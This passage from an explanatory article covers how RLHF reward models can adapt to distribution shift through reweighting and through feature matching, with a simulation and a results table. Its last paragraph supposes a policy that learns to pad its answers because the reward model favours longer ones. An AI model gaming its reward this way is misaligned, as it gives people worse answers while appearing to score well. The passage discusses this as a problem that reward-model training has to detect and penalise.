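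The best evidence for the weights themselves comes from a small simulation in the 2025 paper. Each "response" was a point in the plane, and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units, too simple to fit the true reward everywhere. Ackermann and colleagues used the exact, undamped weights. The retrained reward model was more accurate near the current policy, and after three rounds the policy was nearly optimal, while the standard method stalled. In two dimensions, the old and new response distributions overlapped enough for the weights to be usable, and because the reward model could not fit every region well, reweighting changed which regions it fit best.

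### Matching features instead of reweighting

A reward model can also adapt without a density ratio. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) trains one on labelled pairs from one kind of text and unlabelled examples of another. The method adds two small networks to a language model, a reward head that learns from the labelled pairs and a critic that learns to give the two kinds of text different scores. Training then adjusts the language model's internal features to make the critic's average scores for the two kinds as similar as possible, so the reward head receives similar features for both.

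With a limit on how steeply the critic's score can change, the largest possible gap between its averages under the two distributions is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that points must move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike the KL divergence, it stays informative when the distributions do not overlap. For two normals shifted by δ, it is δ, whereas the average of w² is exp(δ²). Wu and Choudhury bound the error on the new texts by the error on the labelled ones plus K/2 times the Wasserstein distance, where K limits how steeply the reward can change.

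They compared the method with a reward model trained only on the original pairs, and with one trained on labels for the new texts.

| Shift | Original pairs only | Matched features | Labels for the new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese (accuracy) | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Formal to informal posts (accuracy) | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Short arguments to long essays (rank correlation) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

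In the language test, matching features worked as well as new labels. The texts were machine translations of posts from the same forums, so it was reasonable to assume that matching the features would also match the preferences. Long essays differ from short arguments in more than style, and in that test the method closed only a small part of the gap. Unlabelled texts can't show whether people like the same features in both kinds of text.

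Wu and Choudhury did not test the method on a language model that changes during RLHF, where this problem could be worse. Suppose the current model has learned to pad its answers because the reward model gives longer answers higher scores. Padding then distinguishes the current model's responses from the first model's, so matching the features would push the reward model to ignore padding, even though it would need to detect padding to penalise it.
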